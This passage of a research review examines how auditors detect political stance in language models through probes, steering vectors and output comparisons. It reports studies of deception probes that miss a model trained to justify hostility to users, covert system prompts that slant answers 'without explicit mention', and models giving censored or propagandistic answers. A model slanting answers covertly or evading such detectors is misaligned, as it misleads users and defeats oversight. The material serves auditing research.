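Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results. Averaging over a band of middle layers fixed in advance made little difference in six of the models, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% in GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and from 99.0% to 83.3% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Both lower figures are still well above chance, so the probes pick up something the topics share.

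The six topics may share something other than political sensitivity. They all involve China, and the controls have nothing to do with its ruling party, so a direction for "Chinese politics", or just for "China", could pass all of these tests. In Frank's follow-up, the same keyword produced different readings depending on how the question framed it, so the probe isn't simply detecting names. Adding harmless questions about Chinese rivers or railways to the controls would better test whether the direction represents political sensitivity.

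Holding out a topic removes only the cues specific to that topic. A stance probe that passes this test may still rely on an angry tone, or on words such as "freedom" and "justice" that partisans use on every topic.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses part of this problem with two controls: a test on unseen types of scenario and a probe that uses only word features.

Small samples also distort comparisons between directions. Frank first estimated a direction for harmful requests from eight pairs of prompts. In 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the political direction, which would mean the two largely coincide. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

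### Four levels of evidence

Frank proposes that any claim that a model represents a concept should state which of four levels its evidence reaches:

1. The probe separates the examples that trained it.
2. The probe also classifies examples from a category missing from its training data.
3. Intervening on the direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. The way the behaviour breaks down after an intervention reveals what the direction carries.

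When Frank removed the political direction from four models, all four stopped refusing. Three of them mostly gave accurate or partly accurate answers. Qwen3-8B often described the wrong events, which suggests that its direction also carried knowledge of the topic.

By this standard, the political probes of Kim and colleagues reach the third level, because they transferred from lawmakers to newspapers and worked for steering. But they still seem to respond to any viewpoint a text describes. The levels sort evidence by kind, so a direction can reach a high level even if it represents a related concept instead of the one it is named after. For example, removing a direction that represents "China" rather than censorship might also stop a model from censoring questions about China.

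*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, has a checklist that addresses this more directly. Under it, researchers who propose a mechanism should name at least one competing explanation and say how they tried to tell the two apart. They should also show that an intervention changes the target behaviour more than it changes closely related ones. For a stance probe, the known competing explanations are topic, described viewpoints and instructions.

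### Recognising a topic and taking a position

Even if a probe detects political sensitivity, it doesn't show what the model says about the topic. Human raters classified 32 answers in Chinese from each of four models, and one answer could fall into several categories. The table shows their classifications next to the accuracy of the probes on held-out topics.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refusal |
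|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

All four models distinguish the sensitive questions from the others about equally well, yet one repeats the party's position and another gives the facts. Probes also worked on Yi-1.5-9B, but the model refused none of the English questions and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. Frank calls the step from recognising a topic to choosing a kind of answer *routing*, and argues that developers' training after initial text prediction mostly changes this step and leaves the model's knowledge in place.

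Counting refusals can miss censorship that takes the form of slanted answers. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen2.5-7B refused one of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. An AI judge rated the slant of the remaining answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party line), and the average rose with each generation, from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00. An audit that counted only refusals would have rated the newest models the least censored.

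The trend rests on 16 questions per model, and the refusals rose before they fell. The judge also overcounted censorship. In another of Frank's tests, it classed 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. But on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, the judge gave every model about 1. The human raters' 94% for Qwen2.5-7B also supports that model's high score. The slant is real, although the difference between 4.83 and 5.00 means little.

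Even a perfectly accurate topic detector would therefore miss a prompt that moved a model from factual answers to propaganda.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gets closer to measuring stance by using a different label, which records whether a user's request leans towards or against the model's own side of a moral question. The researchers established the model's side by making it choose, then trained a probe to predict the label. The probe performed well above chance in every open model, including on framings of the request that were missing from its training data. The model's side was readable even when the user asked for advocacy and the answer didn't express that side.

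Models mostly take conventional sides on moral questions, so "agrees with the model" may be nearly the same label as "most people would find this acceptable". Separating them would require questions on which the model holds an unusual view.

The study concludes that the framing changes how much the model's position influences its answer, not the position itself. If this result holds up, a hostile prompt could likewise make a model argue against a position it still represents as its own. A stance probe that measures the model's own position would then show no shift, even though users would read slanted answers.

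### Deliberately misaligned directions

Researchers can also estimate how much of a probe's success comes from spurious cues. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) does this for 148 concepts, such as horse and car, using the image classifier ResNet50.

For each concept, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then ran the probe on more images without the concept and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing it. They used these 50 images as the positive examples for a second probe. The second "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any pictures labelled as horses, and its positive examples were all pictures that the ordinary probe had misclassified as horses.

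On fresh images, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, so the misaligned probes kept 24 of the 31 points above chance (50%). The ordinary and misaligned directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sink and toilet, two objects that often appear in the same rooms. Visualisations suggested that the ordinary car probe responded partly to roads and vegetation.

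The experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without a single correct example, so that accuracy isn't enough to establish that a probe has learned its concept. This doesn't imply that three quarters of a probe's success is spurious. The mistakes are images that score high on the ordinary probe, so a second probe trained on them will tend to recover the first one's direction. Some of what the second probe learns may also belong to the concept. For example, a cow mistaken for a horse has four legs and a coat, which help to identify a horse.

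The method would carry over to text easily. An auditor could collect neutral texts that a stance probe scores as conservative, train a second probe on them, and test how well it classifies texts that really are conservative. Reading the misclassified texts would also help. If most of them are about the military or religion, the stance probe has probably learned the topic rather than the stance.

### Lie detectors under role-play

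Researchers have worked on probes for lying longer than on stance probes, and have tested them harder. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's assistant answer, even when the character would believe it.

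The researchers tested eight earlier probes, and most did well at first. But every true answer came with the assistant prompt and every false one with a character prompt, so a probe that detected only the prompt would have scored perfectly. They therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt and tested the probes again.

The study includes tests in which a true answer conflicts with something else a probe might have learned. In the compliance test, the prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is right but breaks the format, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the described-belief test, the prompt includes a statement that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, with a note that this describes her view and does not restrict the answer. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means the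 probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Described belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
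| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows were trained on data in which the system prompt revealed the label, and their performance fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed it. The probes in the next two rows were trained without that cue, and their performance barely changed. They still failed the compliance test, so passing one control does not guarantee passing another.

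The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues built to pass the compliance test. Its training data include orders to give the wrong answer, so in those examples the obedient answer is false. Its result on the compliance test is therefore less interesting than its 0.976 on characters that were not in its training data.

As with the persona-dependent truth probes, a stance auditor may want a reading that follows the character's view. The extra tests help distinguish such a reading from one that reflects only obedience. In Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe's reading followed the bracket rule but not Nora's belief, so its collapse probably reflects obedience. In Gemma 4 31B, the same type of probe passed all the extra tests almost perfectly but still scored only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Another confounder may explain the low score, or the probe's reading may follow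 the view the model has adopted.

### Labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a small game to isolate the problem. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on conversations with rivals, because it was in effect detecting the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the information was clearly present. However, the second probe had about twice as many examples, and the game is much easier than detecting a real lie because the prompt states the bit outright.

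An auditor who retrains a probe for every prompt can mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. The same study tested Llama-3.1-8B with differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. New probes trained for each wording had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across the same prompts. An auditor who saw only the new probes' results might conclude that some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

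The choice of training prompts matters more than most technical choices. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On a test in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, a probe trained with a standard pair scored 0.374, and one trained with a pair written for that kind of dishonesty scored 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test itself were nearly perfect on nine of ten tests, so the activations contained the signal but the standard probe used the wrong direction to detect it.

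The standard probe also flagged fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under instructions that favoured concealment. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe classified telling the truth as deceptive when the role called for a lie. A stance probe built from "You are a conservative" and "You are a liberal" probably depends just as heavily on those sentences. Training several probes on differently worded pairs and checking whether they agree about a suspect prompt would show how strong that dependence is.

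Some value shifts involve no deception for a probe to detect. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to be hostile to users who asked about a particular harmless subject. One version learned only to give hostile replies, and deception probes nearly always caught it. The other also learned to justify the hostility as a way of protecting people, and the probes mostly missed it. Haralambiev argues that these probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, and that a model has no such conflict if it represents its bad behaviour as good.

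The task was artificial, and "believing" overstates what the second version learned, since the probes did detect it when it processed a justification that someone else had written. Still, many prompts that shift a model's values involve no concealment, such as one that makes the model lean right by describing a business owner.

### Four controls for a stance probe

Suppose an auditor has 480 answers on 12 topics, with 20 liberal and 20 conservative answers on each, and trains a probe to tell them apart. The figures below are invented to show how the controls work. In the last two controls, the auditor uses the same probe for every prompt.

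1. *Shuffled labels.* The auditor shuffles the labels within each topic and repeats the whole procedure 200 times, including the choice of the best layer. Say the probe reaches 71% on unseen answers with the true labels, and the luckiest shuffled run reaches 59%. The chance of such a result without any real pattern is then about 1 in 201. This rules out spare capacity and a lucky layer. It doesn't rule out tone or vocabulary, because shuffling breaks their link with the labels too.

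2. *Held-out topics.* The auditor trains on 11 topics, chooses the layer using only those, and tests on the twelfth, for each topic in turn. The lowest score matters as much as the average. If the average is 71% but gun control scores 48%, the gap is about three standard errors with 40 answers, and the probe shouldn't be trusted on prompts about guns. To keep the prompt from giving away the label, the liberal and conservative answers in each test should follow the same prompt.

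3. *Quoted versus adopted views.* Borrowing the idea of Nora, the auditor writes one prompt in which Nora supports rent caps and one in which she opposes them. Each comes in two versions, which tell the model either to answer as Nora or to give its own answer. Suppose that changing Nora's view moves the probe by 1.0 when the model plays her and by 0.7 when the prompt only describes her. Then just 0.3 of the movement comes from adopting the view. The auditor must also check that the model's own answers stay put when the prompt only describes Nora, since a mere description can influence a model. A crude check on the text comes from *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which counts phrases such as "in my view" as a share of all phrases that attribute an opinion to someone. An answer with six of these and two of the "experts argue" kind scores 0.75. If the probe's reading merely follows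 this number, it is detecting a turn of phrase.

4. *Neutral instructions of equal strength.* A fair comparison for a secret-activist prompt would tell the model to promote the Oxford comma in every answer while seeming to have no opinion on punctuation. The auditor writes 100 such prompts, matched to the suspect prompt in length, number of demands and how often the model obeys. Suppose they move the reading by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The shift of 0.9 that stood 4.5 standard deviations above a few mild prompts in the first worked example is now only (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.3 ≈ 2.7 above the average. If one of the 100 neutral prompts exceeds 0.9 as well, an auditor who screens 1,000 harmless but forceful prompts at that threshold should expect around ten false alarms.

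## Steering experiments on political and moral directions

Steering a model along a direction shows whether that direction can influence the model's answers, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. When used for steering, the political probes of Kim and colleagues, the value vectors of Han and colleagues, and the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues each influenced the answers of at least one model.

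It is harder to tell from such a result what the vector represents. A vector might make a model's answers more conservative because it represents a conservative stance. It might instead represent anger, if the conservative training texts happened to be angrier, or it might disturb the model enough to change which answer option it picks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to check what else the vector changed and how unrelated vectors affect the model.

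### One set of vectors in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it took the Political Compass test. They trained a probe on each attention head with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, and the best probe had an accuracy of 0.90. They then steered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total. They added to each head's activations the difference between its mean activations on the two sets of texts, scaled to 25 standard deviations of the head's activations along that direction.

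In English, the scores moved in the intended direction under all 11 phrasings of the question. The same vectors also shifted the scores in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so their effect does not depend on English words in the question.

The side effects were less consistent. The table shows how many of the 62 statements received no valid answer.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
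|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

In Turkish, steering to the left eliminated more than half of the model's answers, while steering to the right eliminated almost none. In Romanian, steering to the right eliminated more answers than steering to the left. A learned reluctance to take one political side could explain either result but not both. A score based on half of the statements is not comparable with one based on all of them.

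The steering vectors also moved the activations by 25 standard deviations, whereas liberal and conservative texts are probably only two or three apart even for the best head, given its accuracy of 0.90. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a shift of the size that a prompt causes would change the model's answers.

### Steering with a direction from lawmakers' tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered the same Llama model with a direction learned from 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of 32, a logistic-regression probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for a difference in means. Tam used the probe's direction as the steering vector, scaled to 15% to 30% of the activation's length, and had the model complete 150 prompts on contested issues.

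Steering reversed the stance of some completions. Given "Medicare for All would", the model praised "a more equitable and effective way to provide healthcare" when steered left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It attributed the second phrase to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, but Tam could find no source for the quotation. Tam argues from such cases that the direction encodes who says what for each side. However, the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the direction, so it can fabricate without an added partisan vector.

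Tam gives examples but no measured effect size, and some of the examples don't fit the claim that steering is predictable. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it. On enlarging the Supreme Court, it quoted Barack Obama calling the idea a "grave threat" when steered left, and defended a larger court as constitutional when steered right. Tam also omits the model's unsteered completions, so it is unclear how much steering changed the output in each case.

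For an auditor, the most interesting prompts are those with no political content. When asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered to the right. Neither list contains anything that an output classifier for political bias should flag. Recommendations for cars and home energy stayed much the same.

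Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral. It still generated text calling Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may rebuild it from other information.

Tam concludes that language models infer a user's party and reflect it back. The experiments don't test this, because the probe used tweets by politicians and the researcher steered the activations. A direct test would put cues about the user's party in the prompt, then check whether the activations shift along the political direction and whether the answers change with them.

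### Steering that ends in refusal

The same kind of steering can affect two models of similar size very differently. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) built vectors from 874 two-option political questions and used the vectors to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B towards conservative answers on 126 others. Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers and never refused. They report that steering Llama mainly increased refusals, which averaged between 5.5% and 10.5% depending on the method and on whether the question came with an argument.

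They attribute the difference to ideological depth, which they define as how reliably a model can adopt a political position on request and how many political features its activations contain. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that an average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. But that count includes all activated features, political or not. Gemma had only about twice as many features that were more active for one side's answers than for the other's. The two models' autoencoders were also trained separately, so one may split activations into more features than the other.

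Kabir and colleagues also removed 71 of Gemma's most relevant political features, and refusals rose on most topics. They conclude that a model may refuse because it lacks the concepts to answer rather than because a safety rule stops it. They acknowledge that general damage may account for some of the failures. Removing 71 equally active features unrelated to politics would show whether refusals rise because the model loses political concepts or because any damage of that size causes them.

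Other results suggest that the same Llama model does not lack the relevant concepts. Gurgurov and colleagues steered it towards conservative answers in English with no loss of valid responses, and Tam obtained fluent conservative prose from it. The refusals seem to depend on the questions and the method as well as on the model. A steering test that measures only left and right answers would miss refusals, and an auditor could mistake a model that has stopped answering for one that has become more moderate.

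### A loyalty vector that raised authority more

Another problem with moral steering is that a vector can raise the scores for other foundations as much as the target score. Yu and colleagues reported only the score for the foundation they were steering, whereas Andersen and Dichas (2026) reported scores for all five foundations in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*.

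They built each vector from a single pair of Norwegian sentences, such as one about loyalty and one about betrayal, by subtracting one sentence's average activations at layer 15 from the other's. They added five times this difference while the model rated the 30 items of a moral foundations questionnaire. Each foundation's score can range from 6 to 36. The table shows the results for a small version of Google's Gemma 4.

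| Vector | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty added | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Loyalty subtracted | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Care and fairness added | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity added | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

Adding the loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, as intended, but it also raised authority by more than eight. Subtracting the vector raised loyalty slightly instead of lowering it. The vector for care and fairness lowered both of its targets and raised the other three moral foundations.

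The loyalty and care-and-fairness vectors both flattened the profile. Flattening can look like success on a summary measure. Subtracting the loyalty vector brought Gemma's profile closer to the average of 1,282 Norwegian respondents, but only because its very high care and fairness scores dropped. The two Qwen3 models' profiles flattened altogether, and with the loyalty vector all five scores ended up within 0.13 points of one another.

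Persona prompts worked much better than the vectors. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who puts individuals first and another who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. In these three models, the two personas' scores differed by 20 to 33 points when the gap on care and fairness was added to the gap on the other foundations. The models can evidently represent the distinction, but the vectors did not capture it.

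That failure is partly due to a crude method. A vector made from one pair of sentences also contains every unrelated difference between them, including tone. The researchers chose the steering strength by testing a different model. Vectors averaged over many pairs may contain fewer unrelated differences, but a study has to report the non-target scores to show this.

### Emotion vectors that move policy answers

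Steering a model with vectors that represent something other than politics can still change its political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered Mistral-7B with emotion vectors while it answered the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that matches German voters with parties. Vectors for positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right.

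The ranking of parties by how closely they matched the model's answers stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. An auditor who checked only which party the model most resembled would have found no shift, even though the model's answers on particular policies had changed.

The result depends on one model because Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%, which left little room for steering to show an effect. A vector for moral reasoning, which contrasted judging acts by rules with judging them by consequences, had less influence. It changed Mistral's answers on moral scenarios as predicted but had no comparable effect on the political questionnaires.

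The emotion result suggests that when a vector from liberal and conservative texts changes a model's policy answers, the cause may be a difference in the texts' mood rather than in their politics. La Cava and Tagarelli addressed a similar possibility by comparing their moral direction with one for pleasant events. Political steering studies could likewise compare their vectors with emotion vectors.

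### What a random vector does

Steering with unrelated vectors can also show how much of an effect comes from steering in any direction. Gilg and colleagues found that a random vector of the same length left their model's choices unchanged. Gurgurov and colleagues, Tam, and Andersen and Dichas report no such control, and Kabir and colleagues don't include one in their main results. Strong steering in any direction may therefore produce the refusals, invented quotations and flattened profiles.

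There is some evidence that adding a random vector can substantially change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, steered two models for traits such as formality and compared each steering vector with a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to it. They measured how far each vector moved the scores across all possible next tokens. The random vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama-3.1-8B. These changes don't necessarily affect the models' political answers.

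A stricter control would shuffle the liberal and conservative labels, recompute the difference in means and rescale it to the original vector's length. Unlike random directions, these shuffled vectors follow directions in which the model's activations naturally vary. If the labels made no real difference, the original vector would move the stance score farther than all of 19 shuffled vectors only 1 time in 20. Shuffled labels can't rule out an effect of mood, so the emotion vectors would still be needed.

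### Answers that move the wrong way

Most of the political results above are averages or selected examples. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of steering on each question separately. They tested two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of two-option questions about traits and behaviours. On several sets, steering made the intended answer less likely for almost half of the questions.

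Some of the variation depended on the answer format. The researchers had balanced the training data so that the intended answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, some vectors worked better when the intended answer was A and others when it was B, and most worked better when it was "Yes". The option that worked better differed between sets of questions, so no single correction would remove the effect.

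Debevc and colleagues showed that always picking the first option shifts a Political Compass score. A steering vector that changes how often a model picks the first option could therefore appear to change its politics. Randomising the order of the options and reporting the results for each order would expose this.

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly still worked, with a rank correlation between the two conditions of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. There was a weak tendency for vectors to transfer less well when the new prompt had changed the model's behaviour more. A steering test under the default prompt may therefore be less informative to an auditor about the prompts that shift the model most.

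*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) offers an explanation for the reversals. A difference in means is the average of many individual differences, one for each pair of training examples, and these can point in different directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each is about 3.2 long, and their average, (3, 0), is almost as long. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), each is still about 3.2 long, but most of each cancels out, and the average, (1, 0), describes neither pair well.

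Braun measured this agreement for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B. Steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way overall, with rates for individual behaviours ranging from 3% to 50%. Behaviours whose training differences agreed more had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the easiest behaviours to steer and more than four times as long for the hardest.

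Vector length may explain part of the link with effect size, since a shorter vector changes the activations less at the same multiplier. Length alone doesn't readily explain the additional reversals. Braun interprets the results to mean that one fixed vector cannot represent some behaviours well.

A left–right steering vector may well fit individual topics poorly, because it averages activation differences from texts about taxes, guns and abortion. Hu and colleagues' work suggests that models represent economic and social questions partly separately. Before steering, researchers could check how closely the differences from each topic align. If those for taxes and abortion point in unrelated directions, a single vector will fit neither topic well.

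### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that moves every answer as intended doesn't identify the direction the model uses. Take a model whose activations at some layer have three entries, and suppose that its leaning towards a conservative answer changes by

2 × (change in first entry) + 1 × (change in second entry) + 0 × (change in third entry)

Adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) or (−1, 4, 0) raises the leaning by the same amount, 2 (for the third vector, −2 + 4 = 2). Yet the second vector is perpendicular to the first, and the third points partly the opposite way from the first, with a cosine of −0.24. Measuring the leaning therefore can't show which of the three was added.

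There are infinitely many such vectors. The model's sensitivities are (2, 1, 0), and any change n whose entries add up to zero when weighted by these numbers, such as (1, −2, 0) or (0, 0, 1), does not change the leaning. So if v steers the model, v + n steers it equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that behaviour alone cannot determine which vector is right.

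Real models have far more directions that leave the measured behaviour unchanged. The Political Compass reduces a model's behaviour to two scores. To a first approximation, the effect of a small push on each score depends only on how sensitive that score is to each of the activation's 4,096 entries. At least 4,094 independent directions therefore have no effect on either score. Recording the probabilities of all four options on all 62 statements gives at most 186 independent measurements, which still leaves at least 3,910 such directions. This holds only for small pushes, because a large push can change the sensitivities themselves. Testing a vector on more varied prompts would reduce the number of these directions but not eliminate them.

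Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. When they added random perpendicular vectors of length one to the steering vector, the classifier-rated trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered negligible. They also compared the difference in means with a second vector, the direction along which the activations for the same texts varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the vectors' effects on the trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

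The mathematics is more convincing than this experiment. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects, but a direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so the researchers could equally have used its negative. If steering is roughly linear, that would have reversed its effect. The match therefore either depends on an arbitrary choice of sign or occurred because both effects were small. In a further test, steering with and without the perpendicular vector differed by about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers. A random vector also changed the next-token scores considerably, so the outputs were similar in the measured trait but not identical.

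Braun's thesis contains better evidence. For each behaviour, Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar and no kind of prompt was consistently best. Their effects on individual questions differed and were sometimes negatively correlated. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore change different answers, a difference that shows up when they are compared question by question but not when only their averages are compared.

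### Why steering well and detecting well are different

A vector can steer a model well but detect prompt-induced shifts poorly, because steering depends on how the later layers respond when the vector is added to the activations, while detection depends on how prompts change those activations.

In the three-entry model, suppose a suspect prompt changes the activation by (1, 0, 3). Only the first entry affects the answer, so the prompt raises the conservative leaning by 2. The third entry might encode that the prompt mentions a political party, which the later layers ignore. The table shows how well four vectors steer the model and how well they detect this prompt.

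| Vector | Change in leaning when added | Reading of the prompt's shift | Leaning explained by movement along the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 4, 0) | 2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The top three vectors steer equally well, but one of them does not detect the prompt and another indicates a shift to the left. The bottom vector gives the strongest reading, but steering with it does not change the answer. It could still be useful for detecting shifts if every prompt that shifted the model also mentioned a party, but it would miss any that didn't.

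A vector can work well for steering but not for detection, or the reverse. The layer La Cava and Tagarelli chose for steering was rarely the best for detection. Hollbeck and colleagues' emotion vectors steer answers to policy questions, but if used to detect stance, they would probably respond to any cheerful or gloomy prompt. Conversely, Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted Qwen's preferences well but barely steered its choices.

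Braun also found that linear classifiers fully separated the two sets of activations, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This evidence is weaker because Braun tested the classifiers on the same activations used to train them. Frank's results with shuffled labels show why this is a problem.

The last column of the table combines the two tests. It comes from keeping only the part of the prompt's shift that lies along a vector v and asking how much that part changes the answer:

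(reading of the shift / ‖v‖²) × (change in leaning when v is added)

For (−1, 4, 0), this is (−1 / 17) × 2 ≈ −0.1. An auditor can measure the same quantity in a real model by running the model without the suspect prompt and adding only the movement along v that the prompt caused. The push is then the size the prompt produced, instead of 25 standard deviations. If the answers shift as much as they did under the prompt, the movement the detector measures is enough to produce the change in stance.

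## Internal readings compared with checks on the text

Whether a probe detects anything that a check on the text would miss depends on how thorough the check is. Most of the text checks described so far used either encoders or judges given one or two answers. An auditor who can collect many answers can use stronger methods.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test whether a provider has changed a chatbot's system prompt, using only the chatbot's answers. The auditor asks a few general questions on a sensitive subject several times each, stores the answers, and does the same again later. The test then has four steps:

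1. A text encoder turns every answer into a list of numbers.
2. The auditor averages the lists in each batch and computes the cosine between the two averages.
3. For each question, the auditor pools the answers from both batches, deals them at random into two new groups, and computes the cosine again. This step is repeated many times.
4. The p-value is the share of random deals with a cosine as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

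If nothing has changed, the real split is like any other random split. The test works much better with several questions than with one. Suppose each batch has three answers per question. Six answers can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the groups leaves the cosine unchanged, so the p-value from one question can't be below 2/20 = 0.1. Five questions allow 20⁵ = 3.2 million splits, enough to detect a small but consistent difference.

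In the experiment closest to a covert prompt, the altered system prompts gave the model sympathy for a conspiracy theory or political scandal and told it to keep quiet about it. One said the model belonged to a community that had researched the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's campaign, and that its values should guide its answers "without explicit mention". The five questions were about other matters, such as economic inequality, national identity and what schools should teach. Across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the test detected 185 of 186 altered prompts and raised two false alarms in 114 comparisons with an unchanged prompt. It also detected, in all 37 trials, a conservative Christian rewrite of the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4.

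These figures show that the test detects changes, but not that it detects slant. Every control used two identical prompts, so a test that reacted to any edit would have scored just as well. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference.

Another reason for doubt is that the list of theories includes two events that really happened: the politically motivated lane closures in New Jersey and the WikiLeaks release of US diplomatic cables. The test missed only one prompt in 186, so it presumably flagged these too, and may be responding to the persona rather than to a conspiracy belief. For example, a model playing a community member may write "I believe" where it would otherwise list both sides. A better control would keep the close-knit community but replace the conspiracy theory with an interest in birdwatching.

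Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who tests an unchanged model every week at the 0.05 threshold has a 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### From one answer to thirty

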